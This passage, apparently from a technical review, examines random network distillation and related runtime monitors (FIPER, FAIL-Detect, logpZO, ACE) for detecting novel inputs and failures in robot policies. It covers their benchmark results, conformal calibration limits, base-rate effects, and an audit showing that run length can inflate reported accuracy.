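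In a comparison on 100 states from an agent's recorded experience, RND gave very different scores to states with the same number of visits. RDD's scores followed 1/n, where n is the number of visits, more closely than DRND's did, and reducing the noise made RDD's scores more like RND's. This supports the claim that RDD reduces the mismatch with visit counts, though the comparison used only states the models had trained on.

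The noise could also help with unfamiliar inputs, at least in the straight-line example, where plain RND had zero error at x = 100 after training on the points 0 and 1. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the two labels makes the fitted line slightly wrong, and the expected error grows as the line extends beyond the training points. The expected squared error is 0.0001 at the training points and 1.98 at x = 100.

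The choice of mean can undo this advantage. Fang and colleagues tried target means of 0, 0.5 and 1 in six tasks and found that 1 worked best, which they explain by noting that a new state then starts with a score near 1. But if the mean is 1 for every input, the predictor can learn to output 1 everywhere, which gives every input a score of zero, even unseen ones. An exploring agent may benefit from the high initial scores before this happens, but a detector uses the predictor after training, so it needs a mean that varies across inputs in ways the predictor cannot extrapolate from the training data.

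Even with a varying mean, RDD remains sensitive to input scale because its σ is fixed, so the score still falls as an image's contrast falls. Noise in the labels also cannot recover information that an encoder has discarded.

On Montezuma's Revenge, Fang and colleagues report average scores of 8,238.5 for RDD, 6,828.5 for DRND and 5,494.3 for RND. The size of RDD's lead is uncertain because they list standard errors of 0.0 for DRND and RND, which is hard to believe for a game with such variable results. On Gravitar, another Atari game, DRND scored highest, with 3,875.2, compared with 3,342.1 for RDD and 3,129.8 for RND.

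### Later variants and independent tests

Jeong and colleagues reran RND and DRND as comparisons for their cosine target on four Atari games and four simulated robot-arm tasks, with five random seeds each. On Montezuma's Revenge, the RND and DRND agents stopped improving while the cosine-target agent kept improving. The cosine target was also the only one to reach 80% success at pushing an object. These runs are independent of DRND's inventors, but they measured returns and success rates. No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison between DRND's scores and true visit counts.

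Researchers have nevertheless adopted the count estimators for other purposes. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) applies DRND's formula to the compressed states of a learned world model to help a program imitate an expert. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies coin flip networks to a language model's internal representations, which almost never repeat exactly, to guide the model's search for solutions to reasoning problems.

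An experiment in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* suggests that the type of random function matters more than the number. The researchers fitted a curve to separate clusters of points with three models: an ensemble of ten networks, one with ten fixed random ReLU networks, and one with ten fixed random functions made of cosine waves. The first two had very little uncertainty in the gaps between the clusters, while the third had more uncertainty further from the data. The random ReLU networks were almost straight lines over the whole range, so the training points on either side of a gap largely determined their values inside it.

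## Comparisons with other detectors on robot policies

Robot policies allow a practical test of RND as a detector, because a robot either completes its task or fails, and researchers can check whether an alarm came before the failure. In 2025 and 2026, three research groups compared RND with other runtime monitors on robot arms. RND alone was not the most accurate monitor overall in any of the three comparisons. Each group also tested a monitor it had proposed itself, which finished at or near the top.

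All the policies learned from recorded demonstrations. Each policy takes the latest camera images and joint readings and generates a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. The robot executes the first few actions, and then the policy plans again. The policies draw each chunk at random from a learned distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different plans. A monitor can score the policy's inputs, its planned actions or both.

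### The two scores in FIPER

FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues, scores both. For the inputs it uses the RND error on embeddings from the policy's own encoder, a score they call RND-OE (for "observation embeddings"). A policy can often cope with one odd frame, so FIPER adds up the errors s over the latest w steps:

$$\eta_t=s_t+s_{t-1}+\dots+s_{t-w+1}.$$

If w is 3 and the alarm threshold is 10, one frame with an error of 6 between two frames with errors of 1 gives a sum of 8 and no alarm. Three consecutive frames with errors of 4 give a sum of 12 and trigger an alarm, although none of them is as unusual as the frame with an error of 6.

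For the planned actions, FIPER uses action-chunk entropy (ACE), which measures how scattered the plans are. At each step it samples between 30 and 256 chunks from the policy, depending on the task, and divides the space around the robot's hand into small cells. If a fraction p_c of the samples put the hand in cell c at some future moment, the entropy for that moment is

$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c .$$

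ACE adds up the entropies for all the moments in the chunk.

Unlike variance, entropy distinguishes a policy with a few clear options from one with no clear plan. If half of a policy's plans pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 cm to the right, the policy has two good options. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy, calculated over cells 1 cm wide, is only 1 bit. If the plans instead spread evenly over a range of 10 cm, the policy has no clear plan. The variance falls to about 8 cm², but the entropy rises to 3.3 bits.

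FIPER raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same step. The reasoning is that a policy can handle some unfamiliar scenes, and that its plans can be scattered for a while even in successful runs.

### The rival monitors

Römer and colleagues compared FIPER and its two parts with four other monitors, none of which needs examples of failure:

- PCA-kmeans reduces each embedding to the directions in which the training embeddings vary most, then groups the training embeddings into 64 clusters. Its score is the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster centre.
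- logpZO trains a flow model, a network that gradually transforms familiar embeddings into Gaussian noise. Its score is the squared length of the noise vector that a new embedding turns into, on the theory that an unfamiliar embedding will turn into an improbable vector.
- RND-A applies RND to the planned actions instead of the observations. Römer and colleagues adapted it from ReDiffuser, a planner that uses the RND error to choose its most reliable plan.
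- STAC (statistical temporal action consistency) samples many chunks at each step and compares them with those from the step before. Successive chunks overlap in time, so a large difference in the overlap suggests erratic planning. But the difference can also be large when the policy commits to one of several good plans, because the alternatives disappear from the next batch.

### Results on five tasks

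The simulated tasks were pushing blocks into boxes of the same colour (Sorting), stacking blocks (Stacking) and pushing a T-shaped object to a target position (PushT). In the real tasks, one robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape (Pretzel) and another pushed a chair under a table (PushChair). The monitors learned from 50 successful runs in each simulated task and 10 in each real one. Many test runs included changes that made failure more likely, such as different block sizes, a differently shaped T or a new starting position for the chair.

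Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the failed runs that a monitor flags and the successful runs that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. Detection time is when the first alarm comes, as a fraction of the maximum run length, and it counts only the failures that the monitor caught. The table shows averages over the five tasks and five random seeds:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
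|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| RND-A | 43% | 80% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| RND-OE | 89% | 45% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| STAC | 52% | 83% | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| logpZO | 55% | 84% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| ACE | 92% | 56% | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER (RND-OE and ACE) | 92% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

RND worked better on observations than on planned actions. RND-OE and logpZO were about equally accurate, but RND-OE caught most failures and interrupted more than half of the successful runs, while logpZO missed nearly half of the failures and raised far fewer false alarms. A different threshold could make either monitor behave more like the other, so these figures do not show which score better separates failures from successes.

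RND-OE was also fast partly because it raised alarms so often. A monitor that flags almost everything at the first step has a detection time near zero, and PCA-kmeans came close to this. On PushT, RND-OE had an average detection time of 0.02, but it flagged 69% of successful runs and 80% of failed ones.

Unfamiliar shapes cannot account for all of those false alarms. The PushT test had 150 runs with the familiar shape, of which about 60 (40%) succeeded, and 150 with changed shapes, of which about 44 (29%) succeeded. RND-OE flagged about 72 of these 104 successful runs. Even if it flagged all 44 successes with changed shapes, it must also have flagged about 28 of the 60 with the familiar shape, or 46%. The thresholds were meant to keep that rate between 1% and 10%.

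One likely cause is that Römer and colleagues set the thresholds on the predictor's own training runs, where its errors are unusually low. They say this worked well in their experiments but suggest that separate runs might bring the false-alarm rate closer to its target. Reuse alone does not explain the result, because they also reused runs for logpZO, which flagged only 7% of the successful PushT runs. Reuse may affect RND more because its predictor fits the training frames so closely. The predictor's widest layer has 4,096 units, more than twice the number of training frames.

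The averages also hide large differences between tasks. This table gives balanced accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds for RND-OE:

| Task | Test runs | RND-OE | logpZO | ACE | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 800 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 300 | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 20 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
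| PushChair | 20 | 0.80 ± 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

On PushChair, the accuracy of RND-OE depended heavily on the random seed. Runs last only 8 steps on average, so ten of them provide about 80 frames. Because each embedding has 96 numbers, that is too few frames to determine even a linear predictor, so the random starting weights have more influence on the score.

In the simulated tasks, adding RND-OE to ACE raised accuracy by at most 0.01. Four-fifths of FIPER's average lead over ACE came from PushChair, where the share of successful runs that raised no alarm rose from 60% to 93%. About two-thirds of the 20 test runs in that task succeeded, so that means roughly four fewer false alarms. The case for including RND therefore rests mostly on a few runs with one robot. Römer and colleagues also do not report testing ACE with logpZO, a combination that might have worked as well or better.

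In some runs of the Pretzel task, the researchers had twisted the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first camera image looked normal, so no monitor could have detected the change at the start, but the rope sprang back after the robot had laid it down. The average detection time for RND-OE was 0.44 in this task, much later than in the other four.

### Windows, thresholds and the AND rule

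Römer and colleagues chose each monitor's window length and type of threshold using a measure they call timestep-wise accuracy. It works like balanced accuracy, except that a failure caught at detection time D counts as 1 − D instead of 1. A monitor that flags every run at the first step scores 0.5, and so does one that never raises an alarm. FIPER averaged 0.65, ACE 0.63, logpZO 0.60 and RND-OE 0.59, all fairly close to 0.5.

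RND-OE on its own worked best with a window of a single step, meaning no summing. The best window was 15 steps for logpZO and STAC, 40 for PCA-kmeans and 45 for ACE, while FIPER used windows of 25 and 50 steps for its two scores. PushChair runs last at most 22 steps, so both of FIPER's sums covered the whole run in that task. The researchers chose these settings on the same five tasks they report, which makes every monitor look somewhat better than it would on a new task. FIPER may have gained the most, since it had two windows to tune.

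Longer windows generally made the monitors more accurate but slower. Summing over the whole run, as originally proposed for STAC, could raise accuracy further, but the alarms came much later. Römer and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy mainly to failed runs lasting longer, which gives them larger sums.

They also tried three types of threshold. Two are conformal, meaning they are designed to limit how often the monitor flags a successful run under familiar conditions. One of these stays constant, and the other is a band that changes over the course of the run. The third type is simpler and is set separately for each step, at a certain number of standard deviations above the average score at that step in successful runs. Because each step is treated separately, a long run has many chances of a false alarm. The next table shows how FIPER performed with each type of threshold, and how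 it performed when either score alone could trigger the alarm (OR) instead of both together (AND).

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Step by step | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| AND | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| AND | Conformal constant | 59% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| OR | Step by step | 100% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.02 |
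| OR | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| OR | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The choice between AND and OR mattered more than most choices of score. Under the OR rule with step-by-step thresholds, the monitor interrupted 95% of the successful runs. Under the AND rule, two of the thresholds gave the same balanced accuracy but very different errors. Römer and colleagues suggest that the more sensitive one suits work close to people, such as surgical assistance, and that a stricter one suits a warehouse, where a person must check every alarm. They add that 78% accuracy may be too low for an assembly line.

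### FAIL-Detect

logpZO comes from FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute published several months before FIPER. They tested nine scores, including RND, mostly with the same kind of conformal band. The four simulated tasks were placing a nut on a peg, passing a hammer between two arms, putting a can in a bin and assembling a tool frame. Each task had a normal version and one in which the camera moved up by 10 cm during the run. The researchers measured balanced accuracy and a weighted version that gives caught failures more weight when failures are rare, which makes 16 comparisons.

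| Score | Simulation: in the top three | Simulation: best | Real robot: in the top three | Real robot: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 of 16 | at least 9 of 16 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| RND | 10 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| STAC | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | not tested | not tested |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

RND was therefore a consistent runner-up. The simulated results come from 1,000 or 2,000 runs each, so they are much less noisy than FIPER's real-world figures. On the real robot, which folded towels and wiped up spills, each comparison used 20 to 50 runs. Rankings do not show how large the gaps were. Even the best score for each task averaged only about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot.

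The two studies had different results on speed. In FAIL-Detect, logpZO was among the three fastest scores in seven of eight simulated comparisons, and RND in only three. In FIPER, RND-OE gave its alarms about twice as early as logpZO. This may be partly because the studies tested different versions of RND. FAIL-Detect's version also took the planned actions as input, and both its networks used the policy's own architecture, at a quarter of the policy's size in simulation and at full size on the real robot. FIPER's version used plain fully connected networks.

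The type of threshold also affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues ran STAC with its original constant threshold and then with their time-varying band. With the band, weighted accuracy on the normal nut task rose from 0.38 to 0.76, and the average alarm came at step 119 instead of step 352. However, accuracy on the hammer task with the moved camera fell from 0.72 to 0.46. Some of STAC's disadvantage in the main comparison therefore came from its threshold rather than its score. STAC was also slower, taking 1.45 seconds per step to sample 256 plans, compared with about 0.04 seconds per step for logpZO.

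On the real robot, thresholds set under normal conditions often failed when the starting conditions changed, for example when the towel was crumpled or a new colour. Most scores then flagged far too many successful runs, in some cases nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended mainly on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, and little on the images.

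logpZO has more in common with RND than its description suggests. Its flow model f trains on embeddings O paired with independent random noise Z. For a time s between 0 and 1, the input is O + s(Z − O) and the correct output is Z − O. To score a new embedding quickly, Xu and colleagues take a single step from s = 0:

$$\hat Z=O+f(O,0).$$

At s = 0 the input contains no information about Z, whose average is zero, so the output that minimises the squared loss is −O. A perfectly trained model would therefore give Ẑ = 0 for every familiar embedding. The score is

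$$\|\hat Z\|^2=\|f(O,0)-(-O)\|^2,$$

which measures how badly the network copies the function −O. In this one-step form, logpZO is a copying error with a simple known target in place of a random one. That may be why the two scores often perform alike, and it means that logpZO can also miss unfamiliar inputs on which its network happens to generalise well.

Neither FAIL-Detect nor FIPER included a deep ensemble, so neither tested the theory that links RND to ensembles. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out because of the compute they require and because Ciosek and colleagues had found that RND did better on images. RND performed at about chance in Cottier's later image benchmark, which weakens the second reason.

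### Vision-language-action models

Newer robot policies are often vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on models pretrained on images and text and can follow written instructions. Römer and colleagues left VLAs for future work. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested RND-OE and other monitors on one VLA, π0.5.

The paper's own monitor, the progress probe, uses a linear function of the VLA's internal activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and compares this with how much should remain at that time in a successful run of average length. If successful runs last 100 steps on average, 20% of the task should remain at step 80. If the probe's estimate is 70%, the score is the difference, 0.5. A high enough score triggers an alarm. Training the probe requires only successful runs, but its score depends directly on elapsed time.

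The simulated test used six tasks, with 50 successful training runs and 100 test runs per task. The next table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones by their highest score. For the last column, the researchers trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, using all 20 possible splits. SAFE-MLP is a classifier that trains on failed runs as well as successful ones.

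| Monitor | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| logpZO | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| RND-OE | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| ACE | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| STAC | 0.477 | 0.482 |

On tasks seen in training, RND-OE did well for a monitor trained without examples of failure. On new tasks, both RND-OE and logpZO lost most of their advantage over chance. For individual moments within a run, RND-OE's AUROC fell even further, from 0.850 on seen tasks to 0.557 on new ones. These drops make sense because both scores measure novelty, and everything in a new task is unfamiliar whether or not the robot succeeds. ACE does not have this problem because it trains no network.

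The comparison between RND-OE and logpZO was not quite fair. Bhardwaj and colleagues classify RND-OE as a monitor of visual input, while their version of logpZO used the VLA's internal activations, so some of logpZO's lead may come from better features. RND-OE was fast, taking 0.25 milliseconds per step, compared with 550 milliseconds for a large vision-language model used to judge the robot's progress.

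Results on a real robot were weaker and less consistent. For individual moments, the AUROC of RND-OE ranged from 0.50 when the robot moved an open bag of sweets to 0.82 when it put a knife in a bowl. Bhardwaj and colleagues list overall averages of 0.78 for the progress probe, 0.69 for logpZO and 0.61 for RND-OE. But averaging the six task scores gives 0.72 for the progress probe, 0.76 for logpZO and 0.63 for RND-OE, which puts logpZO first. Their averages may come from pooling moments across tasks.

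With only 20 test runs per task, such results can vary widely. On the task of pouring coffee beans, the progress probe's AUROC was 0.26 when its training included the task and 0.84 when it did not. RND-OE averaged 0.61 on new tasks with the real robot, almost the same as on tasks seen in training, so it did not drop steeply as it had in simulation.

Other recent tests of VLA monitors left RND out. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE and STAC on π0.5 and on a smaller model, X-VLA, but did not test the RND half of FIPER. To detect unfamiliar observations, it instead proposes measuring how far the features in the policy's last layer are from their training average, relative to their usual spread. It combines this distance with a check on whether successive plans agree, which needs only the plans the robot already generates. ACE and STAC, with 32 sampled plans per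 step, were too slow to run in real time on these models.

In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, the ranking of detectors could change greatly with the policy. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect monitor. On a drawer task, ACE scored 0.89 and STAC 0.18 with the X-VLA policy, but ACE scored 0.31 and STAC 0.72 with π0.5. ACE's clear advantage over STAC in FIPER may therefore not hold for other policies. Seligmann and colleagues' own monitor raises an alarm when either of its two scores is high. This OR rule caused many false alarms in FIPER, but their monitor was among the best on most tasks. Whether AND or OR works better seems to depend on how many false alarms each score raises by itself.

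*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on both successful and failed runs. The monitor used internal features of the policy that had been matched to concepts such as "bowl grasped". In simulation with π0.5, it had an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.988 for a monitor using all the activations. The paper did not compare it with RND or any other monitor trained only on successful runs.

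### Rankings across the tests

Each group had a monitor to promote, so the most informative comparisons are between monitors that the group had not invented. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that logpZO did better than RND-OE on familiar simulated tasks and on the real robot. Römer and colleagues, who had a reason to favour RND-OE, still found logpZO slightly more accurate, although the difference of 0.02 was smaller than the variation across seeds. These results and logpZO's lead in FAIL-Detect suggest that logpZO is slightly more accurate than RND-OE. RND was more accurate than PCA-kmeans in both FIPER and FAIL-Detect.

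RND is not consistently more or less accurate than the monitors of planned actions. ACE was more accurate than RND-OE in the tests by Römer and colleagues. In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, ACE was more accurate than RND-OE on new simulated tasks but less accurate on familiar ones. STAC was about as accurate as RND-OE in FIPER, but close to chance with π0.5 in simulation.

All these rankings come from robots that handle or push objects. *Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes* (Yildirim and Ugur, 2022) used RND in a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians. When the situation is unlike the training data, a hand-written controller takes over from the learned one until conditions look familiar again. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) compared several OOD detectors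 without proposing a new one, and found that standard tests can lead to misleading conclusions, depending on which definition of "unknown" the tester uses. We cannot infer from the robot rankings how RND would compare with other detectors on a game-playing agent or a language-model agent, whose inputs and failures are very different.

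## Why an unfamiliar input is not yet a failure

The robot tests scored RND by how well it predicted failure, although RND's error measures only novelty. A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one, so even a perfect novelty detector would sometimes be wrong about failure. A monitor's published accuracy also depends on how researchers set the alarm threshold and how long the failed runs last, and its usefulness depends on how often the robot fails.

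### Novelty and model error

Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs and showed that a classifier can still be right about many OOD images. They argue that researchers should test monitors on how well they find a model's errors rather than how well they detect OOD images. The classifier still recognised one cat at the strongest brightness level, so an OOD alarm would have been a false alarm. It also labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship, an error that an OOD detector would miss because it would correctly treat the photograph as familiar.

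To see how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which images were foreign. In 18 tests, the foreign images came from classes that the classifier had no label for, so it could only get them wrong. In most of these tests, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images. For example, suppose a classifier mislabels 8 of 100 familiar images and all of 100 foreign ones. The detector flags the 100 foreign images but misses 8 of the 108 errors, or 7.4%. In tests where the foreign images were altered copies of familiar ones, the perfect detector missed a larger share of the errors, and many of its alarms were for images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

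The researchers also compared six real monitors, not including RND, and got different results for finding errors than for finding OOD images. An OOD benchmark is therefore a poor basis for choosing a failure monitor.

Which inputs should trigger an alarm also depends on the model. If engineers retrain a robot policy until it can handle dim light, alarms about dim light become false alarms. An RND detector on raw images would keep giving dim scenes the same scores unless the engineers retrained it too.

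There is some evidence that RND on a policy's embeddings (RND-OE) responds to more than novelty. Römer and colleagues sorted test runs by outcome and by whether they had altered the scene. The average RND-OE score was clearly higher for failures in normal scenes than for successes in altered ones, the opposite of what a score that reflected only the alterations would show. The gap was wider than for PCA-kmeans or logpZO.

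A normal scene can become unfamiliar because the robot has just dropped something, in which case the high score comes too late to warn of the failure. In simulated failures of one vision-language-action model (VLA), Ahmed and colleagues found that 64% to 66% of the frames came after the failure had begun. An average score over a whole failed run may therefore mostly reflect what happened after the failure began.

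The audit *EgoOddball* separated novelty from failure by editing recordings of 20 real attempts to push a chair. It measured novelty as the distance between a frame's features and those of the nearest frames from successful runs, not as the RND error. It used only the opening steps that all runs shared, so differences in run length could not affect the result.

| Edit to the images | Average novelty | AUROC for predicting failure |
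|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 0.94 |
| Brightness cut to 30% | 0.092 | 0.77 |
| Strong blur | 0.240 | 0.47 |
| Black square over a quarter of the image | 0.433 | 0.33 |

The runs had already ended, so the edits could not change their outcomes. But the edits raised the novelty score up to 13-fold and made it useless for predicting failure. With only 20 runs, the AUROCs are very uncertain, but the drops for blur and the black square are too large for chance to explain.

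### What conformal calibration guarantees

A monitor's threshold determines how it trades missed failures against false alarms. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from successful runs alone. The simplest version, with one constant threshold, works as follows:

1. Collect M successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score in each run and sort these M values from lowest to highest.
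3. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate δ.
4. Use the value in position k as the threshold, where k is (1 − δ)(M + 1), rounded up.
5. Raise an alarm when the score in a new run exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the new run is also successful and comes from the same distribution as the others. Leaving ties aside, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in a joint ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top M + 1 − k places, so

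$$P(\text{false alarm})=\frac{M+1-k}{M+1}\le\delta .$$

With 99 runs and δ = 5%, k is 95 and the probability is 5/100.

This argument does not depend on what the score measures. A monitor that gave every run a random number would have the same guarantee and would flag about 5% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones. The guarantee therefore places no limit on missed failures. It also no longer applies when conditions change, as Xu and colleagues found when they crumpled the towels their robot had to fold.

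Small samples limit the guarantee further. Any finite threshold from this method is at most the largest of the M calibration scores. The score of a new successful run exceeds all M of them with probability 1/(M + 1), so the method cannot guarantee a lower false-alarm rate than that. The limit is 9.1% with 10 runs and 2.0% with 50. Guaranteeing 5% requires at least 19 runs, and guaranteeing 1% requires at least 99. If an engineer asks for 5% with only 10 runs, k is 11, but there are only 10 scores. The threshold must then be infinite, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

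Römer and colleagues calibrated with 10 runs on each real robot and averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%. Only the highest of the ten targets, 10%, is above the limit. Their conformal band needs even more data, because it uses some of the runs to find the average score at each step and the rest to set its width. If the runs are split equally, the limit is 1/6, or 17%, with 10 runs and 1/26, or 4%, with 50.

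The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. If the threshold is the largest of 10 scores, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all 10 fall in the lowest 80% of the distribution, in which case the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20%.

FIPER requires two scores to exceed their thresholds at the same time. This preserves the guarantee, because the two scores cannot exceed their thresholds together more often than either does alone. But FIPER got its best results with the step-by-step threshold, which the guarantee does not cover.

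Limiting missed failures requires examples of failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) calibrate a monitor on successful and failed runs, after people have marked when each failure began. They look for thresholds that keep false alarms below a set limit and catch at least a chosen share of failures before they begin. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every trial where the method could certify such a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of certified trials. An engineer who chooses RND because no failed runs are available cannot get this kind of guarantee.

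### Alarms when failures are rare

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong in most of its alarms if failures are rare. Let p be the share of runs that fail. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})},$$

where TPR is the share of failures that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of successes that it leaves alone. For FIPER with its step-by-step threshold, these averaged 91% and 65%. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 5% of them fail. The monitor catches about 45 of the 50 failures, but it also flags about 332 of the 950 successes. Only about 12% of its alarms are right.

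This problem would not show up in FIPER's test runs, because 55% of them failed. At that failure rate, about 76% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Rare failures are more realistic for a robot in regular use. The monitor is still somewhat informative in that case, since the chance of failure is 12% after an alarm and 0.7% in a run without one.

For half of its alarms to be right at a 5% failure rate, the monitor would have to flag no more than 4.8% of successful runs, instead of 35%. Some detectors can do this. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tested one on 2,772 runs of the VLA π0.5, of which 135 (4.9%) failed. The detector caught 80% of the failures and flagged 2.0% of the successes, so about two-thirds of its alarms were right. With a lower threshold, it caught 96% of the failures but flagged 6.1% of the successes, so more than half of its alarms were false.

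How many false alarms a robot can afford depends on what happens after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, analysed the case in which every alarm stops the run and starts a new attempt. They priced a reset at ten times the running cost of a typical successful run. In one of their simulated settings, 13.7% of runs failed, always by reaching the limit of 220 steps. Stopping a failure at once would save those steps, worth about 0.23 resets. Interrupting a success would cost about 1.24 resets, including the repeat attempt. There were about 6.3 successes for each failure, so a detector that caught every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of

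$$\frac{0.23}{6.3\times1.24}\approx 2.9\%.$$

Guaranteeing a rate that low by conformal calibration would take at least 34 successful runs.

Real monitors had to raise even fewer false alarms to be worth using, because they gave their warnings later. One that checked whether the robot's hand had stopped moving caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133. It would have saved time overall only with a false alarm rate below 1.0%, and its actual rate was 7.3%. In the two main settings, the researchers found no monitor that clearly saved time compared with never intervening. They did not test RND. They also counted only lost time, and a failure that could injure someone would justify many more false alarms.

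### The head start from longer runs

Tests of robot monitors usually count an alarm at any step of a failed run as a correct detection, a rule that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states explicitly. Successful runs typically stop when the task is done, while failed ones often continue until a time limit. A longer run gives a monitor more chances to raise an alarm, so even random alarms can seem to detect failure. Suppose a monitor raises alarms at random, with a 2% chance at each step. It would flag 54% of failed runs that last 38 steps, but only 26% of successful runs that last 15. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.64, even though its alarms are unrelated to failure.

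*EgoOddball* measured how much credit a monitor could earn in this way. The auditors added a clock, a fake monitor whose score is the number of steps so far, and put it through the same calibration and choice of settings as the real ones. They also calculated the highest balanced accuracy possible from run length alone. An alarm just after step τ flags every run that lasts longer than τ. If F_S(τ) and F_F(τ) are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by then, the highest possible accuracy is

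$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1+\max_{\tau}\bigl[F_S(\tau)-F_F(\tau)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

If 90% of successes and 10% of failures have ended by some step, a clock set to that step scores 0.9.

Their third check compared monitors at a fixed time, using only runs still in progress. The clock then treats all of these runs alike and scores exactly 0.5. The table shows balanced accuracy on FIPER's five tasks, and the last column counts only alarms in the first quarter of the maximum run length:

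| Task | FIPER | Clock | Best possible from length alone | FIPER, first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Stacking | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PushT | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Pretzel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| PushChair | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On PushT, where every failed run reached the 38-step limit, both methods flagged nearly all the failures, but the clock raised no false alarm on 94% of successful runs, compared with 44% for FIPER. The exception was stacking, where the clock never raised an alarm because its threshold, which was set from successful runs, was too high.

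The clock's success does not show that FIPER catches failures only by raising alarms late. At one typical setting on PushT, only 21% of the failures that FIPER caught had their first alarm after the time by which 95% of the successful calibration runs had ended. The clock also never did significantly better than FIPER on timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit to late alarms. However, a clock can still score well on this measure, and one with an ideally chosen alarm time would have beaten FIPER on Stacking and PushT.

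The audit included both versions of RND. Using the released code and data, the auditors got within 0.05 of the published results on all five tasks for RND-OE, but on only one for RND-A, which scores planned actions. In the first quarter of the run, RND-OE on its own scored 0.58 on Sorting and 0.65 on Stacking, at least as high as the full FIPER monitor's scores. The RND error therefore contains some early information about failure that elapsed time cannot explain, although the advantage over chance is modest.

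The period over which researchers compare monitors can also affect which one they choose. The auditors picked a monitor for Sorting using half of the runs and tested it on the other half. They chose the clock or RND-A when they compared accuracy over full runs, and RND-OE or RND-A when they compared accuracy in the first quarter. Monitors chosen by first-quarter accuracy scored 0.045 higher on that measure on average. An older remedy, which cuts every run to the length of the shortest, led to the same choices.

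The problem extends beyond FIPER. In 21 of 25 published sets of robot runs, run length alone could give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.76. Most of the other four sets let runs continue after success. The auditors confirmed the cause with 816 new simulated runs of one policy. Elapsed time scored 0.50 when all runs lasted equally long and 0.97 when the same runs stopped at success. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues independently found that the number of times the robot had replanned separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000. Limiting the comparison to an early part of each run reduced the AUROC of their progress monitor from 0.979 to 0.637.

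Run length could also have affected the AUROC of 0.874 that Bhardwaj and colleagues found for RND-OE on familiar tasks. They used the highest score in each run, which tends to be larger when a run has more steps.

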